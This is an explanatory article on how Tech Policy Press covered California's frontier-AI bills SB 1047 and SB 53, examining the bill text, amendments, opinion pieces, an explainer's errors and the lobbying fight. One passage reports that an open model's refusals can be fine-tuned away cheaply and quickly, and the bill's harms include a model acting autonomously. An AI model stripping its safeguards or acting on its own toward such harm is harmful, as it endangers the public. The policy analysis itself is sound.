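# How Tech Policy Press covered California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53

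## What was SB 1047, and what did Tech Policy Press publish about it?

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. In 2024 it covered SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and in 2025 Tech Policy Press covered SB 53, a narrower successor that became law. According to its *About us* page, Tech Policy Press publishes reporting, analysis and opinion from journalists, lawyers, researchers, advocates and others, produces a podcast, and hosts fellows. Its donors in 2024 included the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations.

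Justin Hendrix, who founded Tech Policy Press with Bryan Jones, is its chief executive and editor. He previously ran NYC Media Lab and spent more than a decade at The Economist. His profile on the site, *Justin Hendrix*, labels his opinions as his own, and the site attaches a similar disclaimer to everyone else's. So an outside contributor's essay is not the publication's position, and formally neither is a view Hendrix gives on his own podcast.

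### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Other state AI laws of the time mostly dealt with the outputs of AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, gave the examples of Utah, where generative AI systems must disclose that they are synthetic, and Colorado, where developers and deployers of high-risk systems must prevent algorithmic discrimination. Wiener's bill put its main duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and many of those duties applied before training began. People described the bill as anything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

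The version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", whose training had to both use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. If a dollar bought more than 10^18 operations, a model could exceed 10^26 operations and still cost too little to be covered. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would reset the computing threshold every year, while the dollar threshold would change only with inflation.

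SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change what it does. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. This mattered most for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A startup that spent $2 million adapting an open model would not have become a developer under the bill.

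The harms that the bill aimed to prevent were very large. Its definition of "critical harm" had four parts:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
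- harm on the same scale caused by a model working largely on its own, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The last item gave courts some discretion over what counted. But the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed.

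SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Reasonable care is an old idea in law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill listed as existing law the rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. An injured person normally invokes that rule after the harm, but SB 1047 imposed duties before anything had gone wrong. Courts were to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies building comparably powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, though none of these factors was conclusive.

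The main document SB 1047 required was a safety protocol. Before training a model, the developer had to write the protocol, make senior staff responsible for it and publish a redacted copy. The attorney general could ask for the full text. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm, including the risk that somebody would modify the model later, and when the developer would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

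The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives. The definition covered only models that the developer controlled, so it excluded copies of an open model on other people's computers.

An independent auditor would check compliance every year from January 1, 2026. An officer at least as senior as the chief technology officer would sign an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a theft of the model's parameters that raised the risk of critical harm. Companies that operate large computing clusters would have to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, ask what the computing was for, and keep records for seven years.

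The bill's whistleblower protections covered more AI models than its other rules did. A developer could not stop employees from going to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for it. "Employees" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risks. They could report a breach of the bill or any AI model that they had reasonable cause to think posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the other rules to cover or nobody had broken a law.

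SB 1047 also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and others. The bill would only have created a 14-member consortium to design a framework for the cluster and report by January 1, 2026, and even that work would have started only once the legislature had budgeted money for it.

The bill left enforcement mainly to the attorney general, who could sue for damages, court orders and, in some cases, a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

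### How the text changed

Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to do about as well as those models on common benchmarks, so a cheap but capable model might have counted. The August text dropped the benchmark test. The other big changes concerned who would oversee developers, what developers had to show, and when the state could go to court.

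| | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | A new office in the Department of Technology, which would review developers' certifications, issue standards and charge fees | No division. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the Government Operations Agency's rules, and developers would report to the attorney general |
| Legal standard | Developers decide whether they can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability; if not, they must adopt a list of safeguards | Developers take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm |
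| When the state could sue | The attorney general "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone is violating the law; injunctions only for harm or imminent risk | The attorney general "may" sue for any violation; the 10 and 30 percent penalties only for harm or an imminent threat |

Under the February standard, a developer who could rule out dangerous capabilities, with a margin for safety and for later modifications, made a "positive safety determination," certified it under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. A developer who could not rule them out could still train the model, but first had to have the shutdown capability, the cybersecurity and the written protocol in place, and had to hold off if an unreasonable risk remained. The August text removed this distinction and gave every developer of a covered model the same duties, under a more familiar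 standard of care.

The February version of the bill set a harm condition on lawsuits seeking injunctions but not on those seeking the large penalties, and by August the amendments had reversed this. Under the final text, the attorney general could have gone to court before anyone was hurt and asked for an order to write a missing safety protocol, but could have asked for 10 percent of the training cost only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

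Wiener's office had described the early bill more narrowly than its text warranted. In a summary on the California State Senate website, the office wrote that the attorney general could hold a developer accountable for severe harm, or for negligence that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The February text required the attorney general to sue over any suspected violation.

Some of the smaller edits favored developers. The legislature based the penalties on computing costs instead of all non-labor development costs, and it removed a rule that developers and computing clusters publish uniform prices. Other edits were stricter. The August text required annual third-party audits, which the February text had asked for only "as appropriate".

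Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it on May 21. The vote was 32–1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18. The Senate was in effect voting on an earlier bill, since LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a list of the successive drafts, shows five amended versions after that vote, the last two on August 19 and 22. The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 with 48 votes in favor, according to the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. The bill went to Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29.

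### What the publication ran before the veto

Tech Policy Press' coverage from that summer and early fall includes these items:

- **July 22:** Alan Kyle's tracker of California AI bills, a reference page, with updates on August 27 and September 3.
- **August 23:** two opinion pieces on SB 1047.
- **The August roundup:** a digest of the month's policy news.
- **September 6:** an explainer on the bill and the arguments around it by Jesús Alvarado, a reporting fellow at the publication.
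- **September 8:** a podcast in which Hendrix interviewed Alvarado and Khari Johnson, a technology reporter at the news outlet CalMatters.

California legislators were considering many other AI bills at the time. Alan Kyle (2024), in *Tracking California's Proposed AI Legislation*, listed 30 bills in a spreadsheet that readers could filter by topic, 19 from the Assembly and 11 from the Senate. In July, about half had not yet received a "no" vote, and nine concerned privacy. After the Appropriations Committee hearings on August 15, Kyle presumed six bills dead, including one on police use of facial recognition and one to keep the personal information of under-16s out of training data. By September 3, 20 of the 30 had passed both houses. Newsom had already signed one, to stop AI from replacing community college instructors, and had until the end of the month to decide on the other 19.

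One of these lines covered SB 1047, which Kyle summarized as "sweeping restrictions, reporting, and compliance requirements for large AI developers". This describes the reporting and compliance requirements reasonably well, but "restrictions" needs more explanation than one line allows, because the bill forbade releasing a model only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The summary also leaves out the $100 million threshold and the kind of harm at issue. Kyle linked to the two opinion pieces for more detail. Alvarado's explainer appeared three days after that update, when the bill had already passed.

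The podcast, *What's Going On In California?*, covered more topics than the explainer. In it, Justin Hendrix (2024) said that SB 1047 had taken up "most of the publicity, most of the oxygen", and that he was in danger of giving it most of the attention himself. He then turned the conversation to bills on children, AI detection tools and elections. The discussion was imprecise about some details of SB 1047. Alvarado, apparently from memory, described the new oversight body as two people from industry, two academics and one other appointee. The California Legislature's August text gave it nine members: one from industry, one from the open-source community, two academics, three experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and two chosen by the Senate Rules Committee.

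Hendrix and Kyle also judged the election bills in the package differently. Kyle's September 3 update warned that one of the three would probably lead platforms to remove a lot of legal speech, and added, "First Amendment questions abound." Five days later, Hendrix introduced the election measures to his guests by saying, "This seems like uniformly good news to me."

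## What arguments for and against SB 1047 did it publish?

On August 23, 2024, Tech Policy Press published two opinion pieces that criticized SB 1047 for opposite reasons, each linking to the other as related reading. Ben Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, argued that the bill would stop companies from releasing open models. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, argued that lobbyists had already gutted it.

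All three were outside contributors with an interest in the subject. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Eleveld and Jaisimha founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that was backing AB 2013, another California bill, which dealt with disclosing training data. The legislature last amended SB 1047 on August 19 and 22, so the three may have written before the final wording was available. Several of their claims don't match it.

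### The case from open models

Brooks argued that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can change the model, build it into a product or run it on a private computer without the developer's knowledge. But SB 1047, he wrote, would require developers to protect their models against misuse and modification, and to make a model's actions traceable to it. He compared the tracing requirement to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Developers also couldn't take back a model after releasing it, and people had downloaded Meta's open Llama 3 more than eight million times in the previous month.

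He also thought the standard was impossibly high, because a developer would have to "guarantee" that nobody could use the model to cause $500 million of economic losses, even after skilled bad actors had spent $10 million modifying it. The bill also relied on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate", whose meaning a jury would decide only at trial. He expected few if any developers to take that risk, so startups and researchers who build on open models would have to pay a handful of firms for access.

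Brooks conceded that nothing in the bill expressly prohibited open models. He thought this made the bill worse, because an indirect restriction attracts less scrutiny than an explicit ban. He wanted "targeted adjustments to a handful of provisions" but didn't propose any wording.

The weakest word in the piece is "guarantee", because the final text required reasonable care. Brookings listed "guarantee" among the common misreadings of the bill. Even the earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", which the August amendments replaced, explicitly did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings expected the change to make the bill somewhat less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

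That only partly answers the complaint about vagueness. Courts had little experience deciding when publishing a frontier model is careless. The California Legislature's final text required the Government Operations Agency to issue yearly guidance explaining the duties in more detail, but the first guidance wasn't due until January 1, 2027, a year after developers became subject to the large penalties.

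Brooks also left out qualifications when he quoted the bill. It required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections against misuse, and this duty covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty arguably didn't cover copies on strangers' computers. The tracing duty required reasonable care only "to the extent reasonably possible".

Brooks's description of the threshold as $500 million of "economic losses" was also too broad. The bill used that figure only for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for serious crimes by a model acting largely on its own. Brooks gave the example of messenger apps used for fraud. If a gang stole $500 million using scam messages written by a model, that probably wouldn't fit either category, because people were running the scheme, though it might if the model ran the scam by itself. Brooks had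 better support for his claim that the bill covered cumulative harms, since the text counted damage from a "series of cyberattacks", and the catch-all category for harms of comparable severity left more room for argument.

Brooks wrote that "earlier drafts" had insisted on a shutdown capability, which suggests that the legislature had dropped it. The final text kept the requirement, but exempted copies outside the developer's control, such as downloaded copies. The confusion is understandable because, according to Brookings, a June amendment limited the requirement to derivatives that the developer controlled, but left the words "a covered model" without that limit until the final amendments. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2024) welcomed the exception in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* and wrote that it was meant to let open-source developers comply.

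The quoted passages seem to count against Brooks, but they are the parts of the bill that gave open developers the most room, and the parts that gave them the least were left out. Two duties in the final text had no "controlled by the developer" limit. Developers had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and they could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm.

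According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, an analysis of the July version, Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but it probably can't stop a stranger from fine-tuning the refusals away. Brookings reported that removing the safeguards from the leading open models of the time cost less than $2.50 and took 45 minutes. If a model could help someone cause a critical harm once its refusals were gone, the surest way for its developer to comply with the bill might be not to publish it.

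Understanding AI also argued that a model that helps attackers break into computer systems may help defenders even more, and that it wasn't clear a court would let Meta offset the harm against the benefit. When a law has several possible readings and some involve millions of dollars of liability, corporate lawyers tend to advise caution. A later amendment softened the standard to reasonable care, but the duties about derivatives stayed in the bill.

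It is harder to say how soon any of this would have affected an open model. Meta's largest model in July 2024 had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. Brooks expected rapid growth in training budgets to bring "several benign models" into scope soon. Understanding AI said this was possible, but also described a future in which cheaper computing kept the cost of training powerful models under $100 million and the bill covered almost nothing.

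The word "benign" assumes an answer to the main question, which is whether the models are dangerous. Some supporters accepted that the bill might prevent certain open releases and thought it should. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, that was a sign the release should have been stopped. Bengio argued that an open release can't be reversed, so waiting for one before acting would be too late. Both replies depend on the next generation of models being dangerous, and Brooks did not argue that they would be safe.

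### Who answers for a modified model

The bill's rules on fine-tuning determined how much of other people's work the developer of an open model might have to answer for. Suppose a company spends more than $100 million and uses more than 10^26 operations to train an open model, then publishes it. Another firm downloads the model and spends either $9 million or $11 million fine-tuning it.

| Cost of the fine-tuning | Operations used | Who has a developer's duties for the result |
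|---|---|---|
| $9 million | Any number | Not the outside firm; probably the original developer, though the wording is unclear |
| $11 million | Fewer than 3 × 10^25 | The original developer |
| $11 million | 3 × 10^25 or more | The outside firm, which has created a new covered model |

Which $11 million row applies depends on the price of computing. Understanding AI put the cost of 10^26 operations in July 2024 at roughly $100 million, or about 10^18 operations per dollar. At that price, $11 million buys 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of what the bill required, and the outside firm would have had to spend about $30 million to become a developer. For $11 million to be enough, a dollar would have to buy about 2.7 × 10^18 operations. So, if anything, Brooks' "ten million dollars of modification" understated how much outside work could remain the original developer's concern.

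SB 1047's definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $9 million is neither a new covered model nor, unless someone combines it with other software, a derivative. Nobody would then have had duties for it, or for a copy whose safeguards someone removed for $2.50. A court might well have rejected that reading, because the phrase about cost could instead describe the upper limit on fine-tuning, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

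The original developer would also not have been automatically liable for a derivative just because it had duties for it. It would have broken the law only by failing to take reasonable care or by releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk. The original developer would still have had some responsibility despite the outside firm's new status, because its safety protocol had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model and cause a critical harm.

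### The complaint that the bill was too weak

Eleveld and Jaisimha had liked the bill in February. It did nothing about training data, their own concern, but it put a duty of care on AI developers, set up the Frontier Model Division and let the attorney general sue. By August, they wrote, the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". The division had been removed and "requirements became suggestions". They thought the worst change was that the attorney general could now sue only after a model had caused harm, which they compared to holding an offshore oil company accountable for negligent practices only after a disastrous spill.

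The claim about lawsuits is wrong. The attorney general could seek an injunction over any violation, and even the percentage penalties required only an imminent threat. LexisNexis' *AI Doomsday Bill in CA, Possible Wave of Biological Privacy Laws* (2024) had reported the point about imminent danger two days earlier. Brookings mentioned imminent harm but described the harm requirement as a limit on suing, although the bill applies it only to the penalties.

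The duties on safety protocols, incident reports and risky releases were still binding, and the rule on audits had become stricter.

The oil rig comparison does fit the percentage penalties, because the state could not seek them over a skipped test until it led to harm or an imminent threat. Oddly, the California Legislature put no such condition on the fines for companies that operate computing clusters, which could owe up to $50,000 the first time they failed to carry out the required checks on a customer. Brookings agreed that the change had significantly weakened the bill and reported that the AI company Anthropic had requested it, which supports Eleveld and Jaisimha's account of where the pressure came from.

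This amendment helped open developers less than one might expect. It removed the threat of a large fine for a missing document, but a developer could still face a large fine after somebody misused the model. Misuse by strangers is the risk that developers of open models can do least about.

Eleveld and Jaisimha hoped that SB 1047, if it passed, would become a foundation for later laws, and they did not ask for a veto. But they feared that legislators would decide the bill had taken care of AI and ignore the subject in future sessions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, saw the same risk but supported even the weakened bill, because it would do some good if it made a single AI company think harder about what it was doing. Herbert Lin (2024), in *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, thought that making the bill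 law was the best way to improve it.

The veto left the prediction untested. California's legislators passed most of the AI bills on Kyle's list that year, but the worry was about later years.

### The explainer and its errors

On September 6, after the bill had passed, Tech Policy Press published *A Look at California's Sweeping AI Safety Bill*, a reported piece by Jesús Alvarado (2024), one of its fellows. Alvarado interviewed two people with different views and quoted a third from social media.

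Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, partly sided with the critics. Alvarado asked him about the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's argument that the bill would hurt small startups. Kerry had suspected from a distance that some of the reactions were overstated, but after looking at the bill he said, "I think they are legitimate arguments". The explainer doesn't record which provisions changed his mind. On Hendrix's podcast two days later, Alvarado added that Kerry wanted regulation but had always feared that too much would slow innovation, and that they hadn't discussed the details in much depth.

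Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much harsher. He wrote on X that the bill would obstruct open research and rested on "the illusion of 'existential risks' pushed by a handful of delusional think-tanks". He had some basis for linking the bill to those worries. According to Understanding AI, the bill's most important co-sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose head, Dan Hendrycks, put the chance of an existential risk from powerful AI at 80 percent. But the bill's definition of critical harm also covered events far less severe than human extinction, such as a $500 million cyberattack, which could worry even people who dismiss extinction scenarios.

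Michael Cohen, a safety researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, made roughly that case. He told Alvarado that no serious person doubts that some criminals would like to hold hospitals to ransom with a cyberattack. He also warned that if Newsom vetoed the bill and such an attack followed, a future opponent could fairly blame him for it. Cohen's point about criminals establishes a motive, but it doesn't show that a frontier model would help them much. An attack on one hospital would probably fall short of the bill's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, though a series of attacks on many hospitals could reach it.

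Alvarado's account of the bill is less reliable than his interviews. He wrote that it applied to AI systems that cost more than $10 million to train, but that was the threshold for fine-tuning. The threshold for training was $100 million. The mistake makes the argument about startups, which comes right after it, sound much stronger. He later wrote that the bill would regulate all AI companies based in California or doing business there, but most of them would never have trained a covered model.

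He also described a new regulatory body that would write safety standards, monitor the use of AI "across various sectors" and carry out risk assessments. The final text included no such body. The Board of Frontier Models would only approve another agency's rules and guidance, developers would assess the risks of their own models, and no one was assigned to monitor AI use across the economy. The Frontier Model Division had been the closest thing to a new regulator, but Eleveld and Jaisimha had written in Tech Policy Press two weeks earlier that it was gone. Alvarado mentioned a "regulatory body" again on Hendrix's podcast.

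Another passage is garbled. According to Alvarado, the bill was meant to protect consumers from "the incapacitation or destruction of which" would seriously damage security, health or safety. The quoted words come from the bill's definition of critical infrastructure, but the sentence omits the assets and systems they refer to, so readers can't tell what the danger is.

He correctly described other parts of the bill: pre-release testing, whistleblower protections, and the attorney general's power to act when a developer broke the rules, whether or not harm resulted. Readers would have learned more about that power from the explainer than from Eleveld and Jaisimha.

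### Where supporters made their case

Tech Policy Press does not appear to have run a signed article that backed SB 1047 outright before the veto. Bengio published such an article in Fortune, Lin in the Los Angeles Times and Marcus in his own newsletter. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, published in The Nation, accused powerful tech interests of trying to kill the bill while claiming to support AI safety. Alvarado mentioned Lessig's article in parentheses, as a rebuttal to a letter from eight members of Congress who wanted a veto.

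Alvarado wrote warmly of the bill's "proactive approach" and of California's chance to lead on AI governance, but he didn't call on Newsom to sign it. Among the people Tech Policy Press published or quoted at any length on SB 1047 that summer, Cohen, who got one paragraph, came closest to urging Newsom to sign it.

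## How did Hendrix and his colleagues report the lobbying and the split among critics?

On his podcast of September 8, 2024, Hendrix said it wasn't easy to tell what the sides were on SB 1047, or what motivated everyone involved. He called the fight "a much more complicated one" than others he had discussed on the show, where the sides were often obvious, with industry against a bill and civil society for it, or one party for it and the other against.

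He was mostly right. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), the opponents included Firefox maker Mozilla, whose president said it favored regulating AI. Elon Musk, who ran an AI company, supported the bill. The Carnegie Endowment also saw rifts among researchers, companies and policymakers. Still, the biggest companies took much the same positions as usual, with Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all opposing the bill. Criticism from people who wanted those companies to face more regulation was less usual.

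### Hanna, LeCun and the two camps

Hendrix gave the example of Alex Hanna, head of research at Distributed AI Research, a nonprofit created by former Google ethical AI researchers. Hendrix didn't think of Hanna as friendly to the companies, but Hanna's complaint that SB 1047 focused too much on catastrophe sounded to him "almost similar" to that of Meta's Yann LeCun, who had called existential risk an illusion.

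Dropping SB 1047 would have satisfied LeCun, who worried about obstacles to open research, but not Hanna. Hanna had told Johnson, for his CalMatters article (2024), that legislators should consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations because it had already led to racial discrimination. Hanna had also said that California wasn't trying to match Europe's rules.

Hendrix didn't spell this out, but Johnson did in his answer. He first said he agreed with Hanna, so his answer was opinion as well as reporting. He said people in AI ethics mostly want to address existing, proven harms, while people in AI safety can focus more on hypothetical harms they believe are close. He put effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, on the safety side. He thought most lawmakers don't know which kind of expert they are talking to.

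Johnson returned to the two camps at the end of the podcast because he thought it important to mention what they agreed on. People in both camps had told him they wanted developers to test AI before deployment and wanted the law to protect whistleblowers.

The agreement on whistleblower protections followed earlier calls from tech workers. CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) recalled that Google employees had asked for such protections in 2021, after the company fired the co-leads of its Ethical AI team. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google made a similar demand. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote that year's main bill on AI discrimination, helped add the protections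 to SB 1047.

Kokotajlo said that SB 1047 would have either prevented a safety violation he witnessed in 2022 or led an employee to report it promptly. He said Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. It isn't clear that the bill would have covered this, since a small unapproved release might not have broken its rules or posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

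Both camps wanted AI models tested, but for different harms. SB 1047's tests would have checked whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a lender's biased model could have passed all of them. Still, some people who cared mainly about discrimination welcomed the bill. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a nonprofit that had lobbied for Bauer-Kahan's bill, told Johnson that California's AI rules still had "gaping holes" but that SB 1047 was important progress.

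### The discrimination bill and the view from Brussels

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 2930, would have required AI developers to assess the impact of their systems and send the assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department. It would also have banned the use of discriminatory AI, with a fine of $25,000 per violation. The original bill covered housing, finance, insurance and health care, among other sectors. The Senate Appropriations Committee then limited it to employment, where two state agencies were already drafting rules, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it.

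Johnson told Hendrix that it "says a lot" that AB 2930 was the bill that failed. Hanna blamed lawmakers' preoccupation with existential risk, but the breadth of the opposition described in Johnson's article for CalMatters looks like a better explanation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both bills, but AB 2930 also drew opposition from nearly 100 companies across many industries, including the drug company Pfizer and the dating app company Bumble. SB 1047 would have put its main duties on a handful of developers, while AB 2930 threatened fines for businesses that merely used AI. Bauer-Kahan tried again with AB 1018 but held it back in September 2025 after more objections from the tech industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

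Johnson saw a missed opportunity to align California with Europe. Gerard de Graaf, director of the European Union's San Francisco office, had made about half a dozen trips to Sacramento that year to advise legislators. He told Johnson that SB 1047, AB 2930 and AB 3211 (a bill on labeling AI-generated content) would together cover most of the EU AI Act. Of the three, only SB 1047 had passed by the time of the podcast.

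That was de Graaf's rough estimate, and he had been promoting the three bills' alignment with EU law. He was also more positive about the outcome than Johnson's summary suggests. In Johnson's article, he called California a leader and saw some convergence in the bill on disclosing training data, which Eleveld and Jaisimha's group had backed. Industry opposition also doesn't explain every failure. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported AB 3211, but the state Senate still didn't take it up.

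Alvarado drew a mistaken warning from Europe. He recalled a researcher who had found that the EU's AI Act would slow innovation, and connected this with a time when, he thought, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini "weren't allowed in the UK". The UK had left the EU by then, and the Act had not yet taken effect.

### What the companies said and spent

In his explainer two days earlier, Alvarado had reported that companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI were still leading a campaign for a veto. The companies had been sending letters for months. In June, Meta told Wiener that the bill would deter innovation and discourage open releases, and Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to CalMatters.

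The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders went further, claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener disputed this. The version of the bill they criticized made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, which is very different from failing to anticipate misuse.

In its August 21 letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons and competition with China are national matters. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision. This was mostly fair. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, but objected to a state being in charge of them. It added that states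 could usefully make policy on matters like bias in hiring, though it had lobbied against AB 2930, a state bill on that subject.

Johnson told Hendrix that, judging by state filings, OpenAI had hired its first California lobbyist to oppose SB 1047 and give its views on other bills. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) supports the claim that this lobbyist was OpenAI's first in the state, reporting that the company first lobbied California officials in 2024 and spent nearly $140,000 that year. It is harder to confirm that SB 1047 was the reason because California doesn't require companies to report their lobbying spending bill by bill.

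Johnson also said that lobbying dollars did not appear to be "that much higher this year". He said this before the release of the summer's figures, which set a record. CalMatters (2024) analyzed the filings and found that organizations of all kinds spent nearly $168 million lobbying the state between July and September. The total for the first nine months was nearly $420 million, about 16 percent ahead of 2023's average pace. Google spent the most that quarter, more than $10.7 million.

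But most of Google's money had little to do with SB 1047. Google gave $9.75 million to two associations that ran advertisements against two bills that would have made tech companies help pay for journalism. That leaves roughly $1 million for everything else, including the fight over AI. Nobody can tell from these filings, including the record total, what the campaign against SB 1047 cost.

### Did the members of Congress echo the companies?

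On August 15, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the request an "admittedly unusual move". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group. Hendrix introduced the signers as "the California Congressional delegation", which made them sound more representative than they were, since the state has 52 House members.

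Alvarado told Hendrix that the letter repeated much of what big AI companies had been "spewing" on X. He was especially confused to find Ro Khanna's name on it, because he respected the Silicon Valley congressman's work, and he wondered whether he was reading somebody's thread. Johnson also noticed "usual suspect talking points", though he hadn't yet seen OpenAI's letter. Hendrix asked Johnson about the resemblance but didn't accuse the members of anything himself.

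The members did warn about damage to open-source AI and to California's economy, as Meta had in June. But they may also have influenced the bill's opponents in industry. OpenAI wrote six days after the eight members did, cited their letter and quoted an earlier one from Lofgren. The trade association NetChoice and its allies also quoted the eight members approvingly in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

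Some of the members' reasons were closer to Hanna's than to Meta's. Lofgren argued in her first letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She thought the science of testing models was too immature to base a law on. Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that he disagreed with several of her claims and that safety and innovation were complementary.

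Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on August 19, after the amendments. They praised the changes and supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but still opposed the bill. Supporters often said that only a few major firms would have to comply. The two members replied that those firms could then influence the regulators to protect their own power, which would be an odd argument for a large AI company to make.

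The members said they based their views on years of legislative work, including 15 committee hearings since 2019 that focused heavily on AI risks, and on advice from the committee's scientists and engineers. Their staff also talked constantly with academics, civil society, companies and venture capitalists. The members therefore had ample opportunity to hear industry arguments, but the guests offered no evidence that they had simply adopted those arguments.

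Lofgren and Eshoo's case also had weaknesses. To stop AI from helping people make weapons, they wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to build them. That might work for a biological weapon, but it does little about cyberattacks, which the bill also covered. Lofgren also warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off, but businesses that build on closed models already take that risk.

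Johnson agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for Congress. In 2018, opponents of the state's data privacy law had also said that companies would leave and that Congress should act instead. Six years later, Congress still hadn't passed a privacy law. Lofgren and Eshoo pointed out that they had defended California's privacy laws against federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. But they thought AI safety was different because it involved national and international interests.

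Hendrix saw "little immediate hope that Congress will act". He recalled that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had made innovation the "North Star" of his AI forums, and that civil society groups had criticized the resulting plan as too friendly to business. He said California might be stuck in the same catch-22, depending on what Newsom did. He also expected legal challenges to whatever became law. He didn't say whether Newsom should sign SB 1047.

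### The amendments and Anthropic's "endorsement"

Tech Policy Press had already covered the lobbying on August 30, in its *August 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2024) wrote that Wiener had accepted amendments to appease "industry leaders including Anthropic, Amazon, and Alphabet", Google's parent company. Two of the five authors worked at a consulting firm, and the other three were on the publication's staff.

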